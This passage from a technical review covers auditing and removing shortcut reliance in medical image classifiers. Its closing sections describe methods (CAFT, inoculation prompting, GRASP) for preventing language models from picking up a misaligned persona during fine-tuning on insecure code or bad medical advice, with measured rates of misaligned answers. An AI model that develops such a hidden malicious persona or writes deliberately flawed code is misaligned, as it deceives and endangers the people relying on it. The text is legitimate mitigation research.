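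Ben Ahmed and colleagues also suspected that a shortcut had carried over between their sources. A network trained on Spanish COVID-19 images was 88% accurate on images from Arkansas, compared with 68% for one trained on German images. But all the Arkansas patients had COVID-19, so the first network may have scored higher only because it classified more images as positive.

### Adding only one class from a hospital

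An auditor can cut out a marker, but a hospital's stain and scanner affect the whole slide. Kheiri, Rahnamayan and Makrehchi (2026), in *Deceptive bias measurement in deep learning*, change the training data instead of the image. They used slides of two lung cancers, adenocarcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma, from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a collection with slides from many centres. They fine-tuned the later layers of three networks that had ImageNet weights, in two stages:

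1. They trained a network without any images from one target centre, then measured its error rate for each cancer on test images from that centre.
2. They added the centre's images of one cancer to the training data, still withholding the other, then retrained the network and repeated the test on the same images.

In the second stage the network has seen more of the centre's slides, which should help it or at least do no harm. But if it learns that this centre's stain indicates the included cancer, it will start to mistake the withheld cancer for the included one. The researchers measure this with what they call the deceptive signal:

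S = (change in error for the withheld class) − (average change in error for the included classes)

S ranges from −2 to 2, and 0 means that the errors for both cancers changed equally. In one run with Asterand as the target centre, errors on the withheld cancer rose from 48 to 198 out of 256 images. Errors on the included cancer fell from 149 to 2 out of 257. This gives

S = (198 − 48)/256 − (2 − 149)/257 = 0.59 + 0.57 = 1.16

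The table shows averages over five runs for one of the networks, EfficientNet-B0. The first four rows use data from three centres, and the last two rows use data from four centres.

| Target centre | Withheld cancer | Its error rate, no images from the centre | Its error rate, other cancer added | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterand | Adenocarcinoma | 63% | 70% | 0.13 |
| Asterand | Squamous cell | 10% | 57% | 1.01 |
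| Roswell Park | Adenocarcinoma | 37% | 60% | 0.45 |
| Roswell Park | Squamous cell | 30% | 46% | 0.48 |
| Johns Hopkins | Adenocarcinoma | 50% | 75% | 0.35 |
| Johns Hopkins | Squamous cell | 14% | 71% | 1.00 |

The other two networks behaved similarly. The error rate for the withheld cancer rose in all 30 combinations of network, centres and withheld cancer, by 7 to 57 percentage points.

S probably overstates the reliance on a shortcut, because it also counts improvement on the included cancer. That improvement accounts for more than half of the 1.01 in the second row of the table, and a network could achieve it by learning what the cancer looks like on that centre's slides. The rise in errors on the withheld cancer is better evidence, but it has another possible cause. Adding images of only one cancer makes that cancer more common in the training data, which could make the network more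 likely to predict it in every doubtful case. Adding the same number of images of that cancer from another centre would show how much this matters, but Kheiri and colleagues do not report such a control. The method also requires a record of each slide's origin and several rounds of training, so a hospital that buys a finished model cannot use it.

### When the signal and the disease look alike

Age is harder to test than a marker or a stain, because ageing and disease can change the same part of an image. For example, glaucoma and ageing both affect the optic disc at the back of the eye. If deleting age from an embedding makes a glaucoma classifier worse, the classifier may have been treating old eyes as diseased, or the deletion may have removed real signs of glaucoma.

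To separate the two explanations, Sharma (2026), in *Shortcut or Overlap?*, pairs each patient who has the disease with a healthy one whose age differs by at most two years, and where possible of the same sex. Within these pairs, age barely predicts the diagnosis. If age was only a shortcut, deleting it should no longer hurt performance, but if the deletion removes signs of disease, the harm should persist. As a control, Sharma also deletes directions calculated after shuffling the ages and sexes among the patients.

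On PAPILA, a glaucoma dataset in which the healthy patients are younger, deleting age and sex information lowered the AUC of classifiers built on three encoders by 0.03 to 0.09. After matching 79 pairs by age, Sharma could no longer detect a loss beyond the control. For enlarged hearts on chest X-rays, a small loss remained after matching by age but disappeared after matching by sex as well. Matching by age alone would have made a shortcut based on sex look like real biology.

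The test detected real overlap that Sharma had planted, but the smallest amount produced a loss of only 0.004 in AUC on one eye encoder. On another encoder, a planted shortcut without any overlap produced an apparent loss of 0.005. The test therefore can't identify an overlap worth less than about 0.005. It also trains a new last layer after each deletion, so it measures how much a classifier would lose without the signal, not how much a particular deployed classifier uses it.

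Sharma suggests that auditors who can see only a model's scores check whether those scores rise with age among healthy patients. After fine-tuning on PAPILA, this correlation between score and age nearly doubled while the AUC stayed the same.

### An audit sequence and the number of cases it needs

The different tests come from research traditions that developed largely in parallel, and *ShortKit-ML*, a toolkit for medical image embeddings, brings several of them together. An auditor with a suspected signal could work in this order:

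1. Record the hospital, scanner, date and visible marks for each case, and calculate how well each of these alone predicts the label. A low figure does not clear a signal, since networks have learned to use rulers that were barely predictive, and a model can inherit a signal from pretraining.
2. Divide the test results by signal and label together, and report error rates at the threshold that users will apply.
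3. Test on outside sources that each supplied both sick and healthy patients.
4. Add the signal to images without it and remove it from images with it. Make random edits of the same size, and count how many diagnoses change in each case.
5. If nobody can edit the signal cleanly, match patients on it or retrain with one class withheld.
6. Repeat the tests whenever the developers retrain the model.

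The second step often fails for lack of cases. If a model makes errors on a share p of n independent cases, an approximate 95% confidence interval for its true error rate is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

In the Asterand run, the network initially misclassified 48 of 256 images of the withheld cancer, an error rate p of 0.1875. The margin is 1.96 × √(0.1875 × 0.8125/256) = 0.048, so the interval runs from 14.0% to 23.5%. With the same error rate in a subgroup of only 25 images, the interval would run from about 3% to 34%, which is too wide to tell a good model from a bad one.

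Rearranging the formula gives the number of cases needed for a chosen margin m:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

Estimating an error rate near 19% with a margin of five percentage points takes about 235 cases, and a margin of ten takes about 59. Each case has to be a different patient, because a model tends to get images of the same patient all right or all wrong. The formula doesn't work when the model makes no errors, because it then gives a margin of zero. A model that makes no errors on 30 cases could still have a true error rate of nearly 10%.

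Of the 4,000 X-rays, 2.5% show healthy patients and have dark borders. An auditor who sampled at random from the same sources would need about 9,400 X-rays to obtain 235 of these, so searching the hospital's records for them directly takes much less work. Editing images can reduce the number needed further because each edited image can be compared with its original. The pen-mark experiment, for example, used only 107 benign moles to show that ink caused false alarms.

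## Removing a model's reliance on a spurious signal

If an audit shows that a model relies on the dark border, the best remedy is usually better data. Wang and Russakovsky found that rebalancing the fine-tuning data can also counter a bias inherited from pretraining. When the missing cases are rare or impossible to collect, developers can instead change how the model trains, which encoder it uses, or which updates fine-tuning can make.

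### Training for the worst group

Ordinary training minimises the average error, so a model trained on the 4,000 X-rays relies on the border. The table divides these images into four groups by border and diagnosis. It is based on the assumption that the lungs suggest the wrong diagnosis equally often in each group.

| Group | Images | Errors, border-only classifier | Errors, lungs-only classifier |
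|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, dark border | 1,900 | 0% | 15% |
| Healthy, light border | 1,900 | 0% | 15% |
| Healthy, dark border | 100 | 100% | 15% |
| Pneumonia, light border | 100 | 100% | 15% |
| Average over images | | 5% | 15% |
| Average over groups | | 50% | 15% |
| Worst group | | 100% | 15% |

Reweighting by group makes each group count equally, so an image from a group of 100 counts 19 times as much as one from a group of 1,900. The border then no longer predicts the label. Discarding images until every group has 100 also balances the groups, but leaves only 400 of the 4,000 images.

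Worst-group training goes further and minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

min over θ of max over g of L_g(θ)

Here θ is the model's weights and L_g is the average loss in group g. Sagawa and colleagues introduced the best-known version, group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO), in 2019. It uses a softer form of this objective, in which each group has its own weight. After every step, the software multiplies each group's weight by e^(ηL_g), where η is a small constant, then rescales the group weights so that they add up to 1. If one group's loss stays at 3.00 and another's at 0.05, with η = 0.01, the first group's weight grows 19-fold relative to the second's in 100 steps.

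Both methods require someone to record the label and the spurious signal for every training image. They can also fail if a large network memorises the 200 exceptions, because how the groups are weighted hardly matters once the loss is near zero in every group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore combined their objective with strong regularisation, which makes it harder for a network to fit every training example.

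### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, proposed a much cheaper method:

1. Train the whole network in the ordinary way, shortcut included.
2. Throw away the last layer and freeze the encoder.
3. Train a new last layer on a small dataset with equal numbers from every group.

The new layer is a logistic regression with a penalty that pushes unhelpful weights to exactly zero. The researchers trained it on ten random balanced subsets and averaged the results. Only the small dataset needs group labels. The table shows accuracy on the worst-performing group in four standard tests. One of these, CivilComments, is a collection of online comments to classify as toxic or not.

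| Dataset | Spurious signal | Ordinary training | Group DRO | Last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Background | 74.9% | 91.4% | 92.9% |
| CelebA, blond hair | Gender | 46.9% | 88.9% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | Negation words | 65.9% | 77.7% | 74.7% |
| CivilComments | Mention of a group, such as women or Muslims | 55.6% | 69.9% | 70.1% |

Retraining the last layer did about as well as Group DRO on three of the datasets and three points worse on MultiNLI. Average accuracy fell by 0.7 to 4.9 percentage points compared with ordinary training. Some loss is expected, because the average reflects the training mix, in which the shortcut usually gives the right answer. Once the embeddings are computed, retraining takes minutes on a single graphics processor, even with 1.2 million images. Group DRO requires training the whole network several times to find good settings.

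This success implies that the encoder had already learned the task signal and that the last layer gave it too little weight. Kirichenko and colleagues checked this by testing Waterbirds networks on pictures of birds on a plain grey background. A network trained with the background matching the bird in every picture scored 38.4% on the worst group of ordinary test pictures but 94% on the grey ones. A network trained on balanced backgrounds scored 94.7% on the grey ones, so the first network could recognise birds almost as well but didn't rely on them in the ordinary pictures.

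The Waterbirds networks started from ImageNet weights, so they may already have learned about birds. To rule this out, the researchers trained small networks from scratch on pictures with an easy image in the top half and a harder one below. When the top half always matched the label, the networks got every picture in the worst group wrong. A new last layer could still classify the lower half accurately when it showed handwritten digits or clothes. With cars and trucks, the hardest of the three versions, it could do so only if the networks' training data included a few mismatched pictures. A shortcut can therefore keep an encoder from learning the task signal properly, but only in fairly extreme conditions.

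Later work supports and extends the method. Kirichenko and colleagues report that Izmailov and colleagues (2022) found that ordinary training produces features about as useful as those from Group DRO. Qiu and colleagues (2023) removed the need for a balanced dataset by retraining the last layer on held-out training examples, giving more weight to those with a high loss.

### Features that mix the signal with the task

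A new last layer can only recombine the numbers the encoder gives it. If the encoder outputs lungs + border and lungs − border, adding the two cancels the border signal. If it outputs only lungs + border, no choice of weights can keep the lung signal and remove the border signal.

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, found features of this second kind in a skin cancer network. In their ISIC images, nearly half of the benign lesions had a coloured patch stuck to the skin nearby, and none of the malignant ones did. They pasted patches into images of malignant lesions to create the missing group, then retrained the last layer on 240 balanced images.

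| Group | Ordinary training | Last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

In the new layer, 96% of the weights were zero, which removed many features that responded only to patches or to the edges of the picture. But some of the remaining features responded to the lesion in pictures without a patch and to the patch in pictures with one.

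After retraining, the network detected many more cancers, but it also misclassified 22% of benign lesions without a patch as malignant, up from 6%. Part of this change probably came from the mix of training images rather than from the patches. Half of the retraining images were malignant, compared with only 12% of the original training images, which would make the new layer more likely to predict cancer.

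The results for patches are also odd. Before retraining, pasting in a patch did not make the network miss more cancers, as it should have if the network associated patches with the benign class. After retraining, the network did better on images with patches in both classes. It may have learned to distinguish pasted patches, which appeared only in cancer images, from real ones, which appeared only in benign images. If so, the balanced dataset introduced a new shortcut, but Le and colleagues did not test for this.

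Some reliance is also built into a network's earlier layers, so retraining the last layer can't undo it. Networks trained on ImageNet tend to classify objects by texture instead of shape. On pictures where the two conflict, an ordinary ResNet-50 classified by shape 21.4% of the time. Kirichenko and colleagues raised this to 34.0% by retraining the last layer on images with altered textures. Training the whole network on those images raised it to 81.4%.

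### Retraining the encoder to ignore the laboratory

In pathology, many teams build classifiers on the same frozen encoder, so correcting the encoder could help all of them. Alexandre Filiot and three colleagues at the company Waiv report such a correction in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*. Fine-tuning raised the average PathoROB robustness index of ten encoders from 0.72 to 0.87. An index of 1 means that biological signals completely dominate hospital signals.

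Phikon-v2, one of the least robust encoders, rose from 0.47 to 0.81 on the robustness index. The researchers sorted its embeddings of lymph node patches into clusters without labels, then compared the clusters with the hospitals and the diagnoses using the adjusted Rand index, which is about 0 for chance agreement and 1 for a perfect match. Fine-tuning lowered the clusters' score for hospital from 0.46 to 0.01 and raised their score for cancer from 0.00 to 0.67. The fine-tuning data included none of the five hospitals, so the encoder had not simply learned to ignore those five. The older Phikon improved much less on the same patches, from 0.01 to 0.24 on the robustness index, so the hospital still dominated its embeddings.

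Making the encoders more robust did not obviously make them worse at other tasks. Average performance at predicting gene activity improved for nine of the ten encoders, and average performance on a set of 63 whole-slide tasks improved for all ten. But the paper does not describe the fine-tuning procedure, so outsiders cannot repeat the work or apply it to another encoder, though they can test the two corrected encoders that Waiv has released.

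SPECTRA, a method whose procedure has been published, gives similar results. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) describes how SPECTRA uses PLISM, a public dataset of 46 human tissue types. PLISM's creators cut neighbouring slices from the same block, stained them in 13 ways and scanned each on seven scanners. They then used software to align the 91 resulting scans, so that each of 16,278 locations appears in all of them.

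Each training step takes 900 locations under two combinations of stain and scanner. For each patch in the first set, the encoder has to find its counterpart in the second. Leaving out some extra weights, the loss for patch i is

−log [exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ)]

where sᵢⱼ is the similarity between patch i in the first set and patch j in the second, and τ is a constant, 0.07. This resembles SimCLR, but with an important difference. In the imaginary SimCLR batch from eight hospitals, recognising the hospital supplied three of the seven bits needed to find a match. Here all 900 candidates have the same stain and scanner, so recognising them supplies none.

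SPECTRA trains only LoRA weights, which are less than 5% of the encoder's size, and needs no labels for disease or hospital. The best versions appeared within 200 training steps. The index rose for all seven encoders, by 0.05 to 0.37, and Phikon-v2 reached 0.84. These gains are somewhat optimistic because the researchers used the same index to decide when to stop training. The results on 38 slide-level tasks are better evidence because those tasks were not used in that decision. Average AUC on them rose for every encoder, by 0.009 to 0.038.

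SPECTRA lowered accuracy in 20 of 21 comparisons on a set of cancer images from TCGA, by an average of five percentage points. Each site code in TCGA belongs to one hospital and one type of cancer, so an encoder that recognises the site can infer the cancer type. The original encoders may have scored well by doing this, in which case the drop reflects less reliance on the site and is an improvement. But SPECTRA also matches neighbouring slices of tissue, which contain slightly different cells, and this could teach an encoder to ignore real biological detail. The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations. Predicted probabilities also became less reliable for four of the seven encoders.

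### Correcting colours or embeddings instead

Stain normalisation adjusts each picture's colours to match a reference, without changing the encoder. It needs little computation and no labels, but colour is only part of a site signature, since scanners also differ in sharpness and compression. Adjusting the colours can also remove useful information about the tissue.

*Impact of stain variation and color normalization for prognostic predictions in pathology* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested normalisation on two batches of slides that a laboratory had prepared from the same tissue blocks at different times. A network trained on the first batch failed on the second, even after normalisation. Because the tissue came from the same patients, differences between patients can't explain the failure.

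*Mitigating Batch Effects in Histopathology via Language-Mediated Robust Embedding Generation* (2026) compared two common normalisation methods, Reinhard and Macenko, on lymph node slides in which the hospital predicted the label to varying degrees. Reinhard protected the models less well than Macenko. When the hospital predicted the label perfectly in training, several encoders had an AUC near zero with Reinhard, meaning they ranked almost every pair of slides the wrong way round. They must still have been detecting the hospital.

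Batch correction adjusts the embeddings instead of the pictures. Methods such as ComBat and Harmony come from genetics, and *Sources of Batch Effects in Histopathology* warns that technical and biological differences are hard to separate. For example, the simplest correction, which subtracts each hospital's average embedding, can remove biological differences too. Suppose one number in the embedding is +1 for ill patients and −1 for healthy ones. Its average is 0.9 at hospital A, where 95% of patients are ill, and −0.9 at hospital B, where 5% are ill. After the subtraction, the number is 0.1 for an ill patient at A and −0.1 for a healthy patient at B. The gap between the two most common kinds of patient has shrunk from 2 to 0.2, even though the number contained no hospital signal.

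Filiot and colleagues argue that correcting the finished embedding is not enough. In one encoder, a change of scanner seemed to shift all the embeddings by about the same amount, which could be undone by subtracting the shift. But their fine-tuning made the encoder's internal activations less sensitive to the scanner about eight layers earlier than before. This shows that fine-tuning changed more than the output, but not that correcting the output would have failed, and they do not report a direct comparison. In tests by Kömen and colleagues, such corrections reduced serious errors but did not eliminate them.

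One compromise is to place a small trainable network after the frozen encoder. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Hospital Domain Bias in Pathology Foundation Models*, Zhang (2026) trained such a network against a classifier that predicted the hospital from the network's output. As the classifier improved, training adjusted the network to make those predictions less accurate. This method requires hospital labels. The hospital became much harder to predict, while disease classification stayed as good or improved. The result is encouraging, though a different classifier may still be able to detect the hospital signal.

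### Keeping a concept out of language model training

With language models, the unwanted signal is often a concept such as malice, and nobody can crop or recolour it. Casademunt and colleagues (2025) proposed concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which removes the concept from the model's activations while it trains. If v is a direction of length 1 that represents the concept, the software replaces each activation h with

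h − (h·v)v

The model can then no longer use that direction to lower its training loss, so it has to learn the task another way. To find the direction, the developers either apply a sparse autoencoder to the activations or look for the directions in which the activations vary most. Someone then has to decide which results represent the unwanted concept.

Inoculation prompting, another proposal from 2025, adds an instruction to the training prompts that openly requests the unwanted trait, such as "write code with a hidden flaw". Developers leave the instruction out when the model is in use. During training, the instruction makes the trait predictable from the prompt. If it raises the probability of the malicious manner from 0.01 to 0.5, the loss from that manner falls from 4.6 to 0.7, and training pushes the model much less toward being malicious in general. The method takes almost no extra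 work, but developers must know which trait to name.

The educational version of the insecure code dataset worked in a similar way, but the wording of its requests became a cue for misaligned answers. An inoculating instruction could become such a cue too.

### How GRASP finds and blocks a direction

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues wanted a method that works even when nobody knows what the unwanted concept is. Their account treats the curator's intent as a confounder that gives every example the same persona. GRASP looks for that persona in the weight changes that ordinary fine-tuning produces:

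1. Fine-tune the model with LoRA as usual, and record the change ΔW in each weight matrix.
2. Find the strongest pattern in each ΔW. A singular value decomposition writes a matrix as a sum of simple patterns σuvᵀ, where v is the input direction to which the pattern responds, u is the output direction in which it pushes, and σ is its strength. GRASP keeps u and v for the largest σ.
3. Discard the fine-tuned weights and start again from the pretrained model. At every step, remove the part of the gradient g that would strengthen the pattern:

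g − (uᵀgv)uvᵀ

Suppose ordinary fine-tuning changes a small matrix by

ΔW = [5 4; 4 5]

where the semicolon separates the rows. This splits into two patterns:

9 × [½ ½; ½ ½] + 1 × [½ −½; −½ ½]

The first pattern is nine times as strong, so GRASP blocks it. Suppose a gradient in the second round of training is [3 1; 2 4]. Its overlap with the blocked pattern is ½ × (3 + 1 + 2 + 4) = 5. Subtracting 5 times the pattern takes 2.5 from every entry and leaves [0.5 −1.5; −0.5 1.5]. These entries add to zero, so the update can't strengthen the blocked pattern, but it can still change the matrix in other ways.

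The method assumes that the strongest pattern is the persona and not the task. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues prove that this holds approximately under three conditions. The persona must push the weights in the same direction in every example, its push must be much stronger than the task's, and the task must be varied enough to spread its push over many directions. If the persona's average push is a, the task's is m, and the task's push is spread evenly over r directions, the match between the pattern that GRASP finds and the true persona is at least

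1 − 2m/(a√r)

minus an error that shrinks as the dataset grows. A value of 1 would be a perfect match. If the persona's push is four times the task's and r = 25, the match is at least 0.9, and blocking the pattern removes at most a fifth of the task's average push. If the persona's push is only twice the task's and the task has a single direction, the formula gives 0 and guarantees nothing. On a simple, repetitive task, GRASP could block the task itself.

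### Results on three tasks

The researchers tested GRASP on the insecure code, on 7,049 conversations containing subtly bad medical advice, and on the right-leaning Reddit posts about finance. In the table, "unwanted effect" is the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions, excluding incoherent answers, or, for the Reddit posts, the average political score, where 1 is right-leaning. The task score for the insecure code is the share of code that is vulnerable. The other two task scores are out of 5 and rate how closely medical answers followed the instructions behind the training data and the substance of the financial advice. For the medical and financial datasets, they also tried editing the model's activations, either during training or when the model was in use, to remove the direction GRASP had found.

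| Fine-tuning data | Method | Unwanted effect | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| | CAFT, directions of most variation | 0.5% | 84.8% |
| | CAFT, sparse autoencoder | 2.4% | 87.3% |
| | GRASP | 0.0% | 92.3% |
| Bad medical advice | Ordinary fine-tuning | 2.7% | 2.28 |
| | Direction removed in training | 1.3% | 2.85 |
| | Direction removed in use | 0.3% | 1.18 |
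| | GRASP | 0.5% | 2.28 |
| Reddit finance posts | No fine-tuning | 0.336 | 1.69 |
| | Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.473 | 0.77 |
| | Direction removed in training | 0.459 | 0.87 |
| | Direction removed in use | 0.416 | 0.82 |
| | GRASP | 0.397 | 0.99 |

The insecure code gives the clearest result. The original model wrote vulnerable code 39.9% of the time. GRASP raised this to 92.3%, which is 97% of the increase from ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 83% and 88% for the two versions of CAFT. If the blocked pattern had been the task itself, the score should have been much lower. However, GRASP needed three passes through the data to reach 92.3%. After two passes, about as many as ordinary fine-tuning used, it scored 86.2%. Including the initial run used to find the pattern, GRASP takes more than twice as much training as ordinary fine-tuning.

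The misalignment figures come from 100 answers to each of the same eight questions, none of which mentions code. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues do not report a test with the coding cues that Dubiński and colleagues used, so the 0.0% figure may not hold for prompts that look like coding tasks.

On the Reddit posts, GRASP cut the political shift by more than half and led to better financial advice than ordinary fine-tuning did. But the model without any fine-tuning was even less right-leaning and gave much better advice. Developers who wanted a useful financial adviser should not have trained on this dataset, even with a corrected training procedure.

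### When another signal takes its place

When one route to a shortcut is blocked, a model may find another, because the shortcut still helps it fit the training data. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues found evidence of this when they replaced GRASP's direction with one calculated from examples labelled as aligned or misaligned. After one pass through the data, 0.6% of answers were misaligned, but after two passes 3.3% were, close to the 4.0% from ordinary fine-tuning. They conclude that the model had found other directions to encode the persona. GRASP's own direction remained effective for three passes, the longest they trained, perhaps because it captured the persona more completely.

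The same thing can happen with images. Developers could crop out the metal token that reveals the hospital, but Zech and colleagues found that most regions of an X-ray reveal it too. Balancing the groups by hospital is safer than balancing them by token. Once each hospital has the same share of positive labels, no mark, noticed or not, can predict the diagnosis merely by revealing the hospital.

### When the removed direction carries part of the task

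A direction that represents a spurious signal may also carry information that the model needs. In the medical advice case, removing the direction while the model was in use nearly eliminated misalignment, but the model then engaged with only 33% of medical questions. The loss of accuracy on TCGA after SPECTRA may be another example. Developers can use the matching test that Sharma applied to age and glaucoma to check whether a removal has destroyed real information.

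GRASP avoids some of this damage because it leaves the pretrained model's use of the direction intact and only stops fine-tuning from adding to it. But if the model already relied on a spurious signal before fine-tuning, as Salman and colleagues' networks relied on the yellow square, GRASP would tend to preserve that reliance. Developers would need a different remedy for shortcuts from pretraining.

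### Groups that nobody has named

Group DRO and last-layer retraining protect only the groups that developers define. Suppose developers balance the X-rays by hospital, but the sickest patients in each hospital are X-rayed with a portable scanner. The model can still use signs of the portable scanner, and its accuracy may look excellent even on the worst-performing group the developers defined.

Some methods look for the difficult examples automatically. Just Train Twice trains one network, finds the examples it gets wrong, and gives them more weight when training a second. On CelebA this raised worst-group accuracy from 46.9% to 81.1%, compared with 88.9% for Group DRO, which uses group labels. But Kirichenko and colleagues point out that nearly all such methods still need labelled groups to choose their settings.

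GRASP needs no group labels, but it blocks only the strongest pattern, so it may miss a weak signal, such as the rulers in the ISIC images. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues suggest checking whether one pattern is clearly stronger than the rest. In their tests, the strongest pattern was on average 2.3 times as strong as the next for the medical data and 2.8 times for the financial data. They also recommend that someone who knows the subject inspect the pattern before blocking it, since strength alone doesn't distinguish a spurious signal from a legitimate one.
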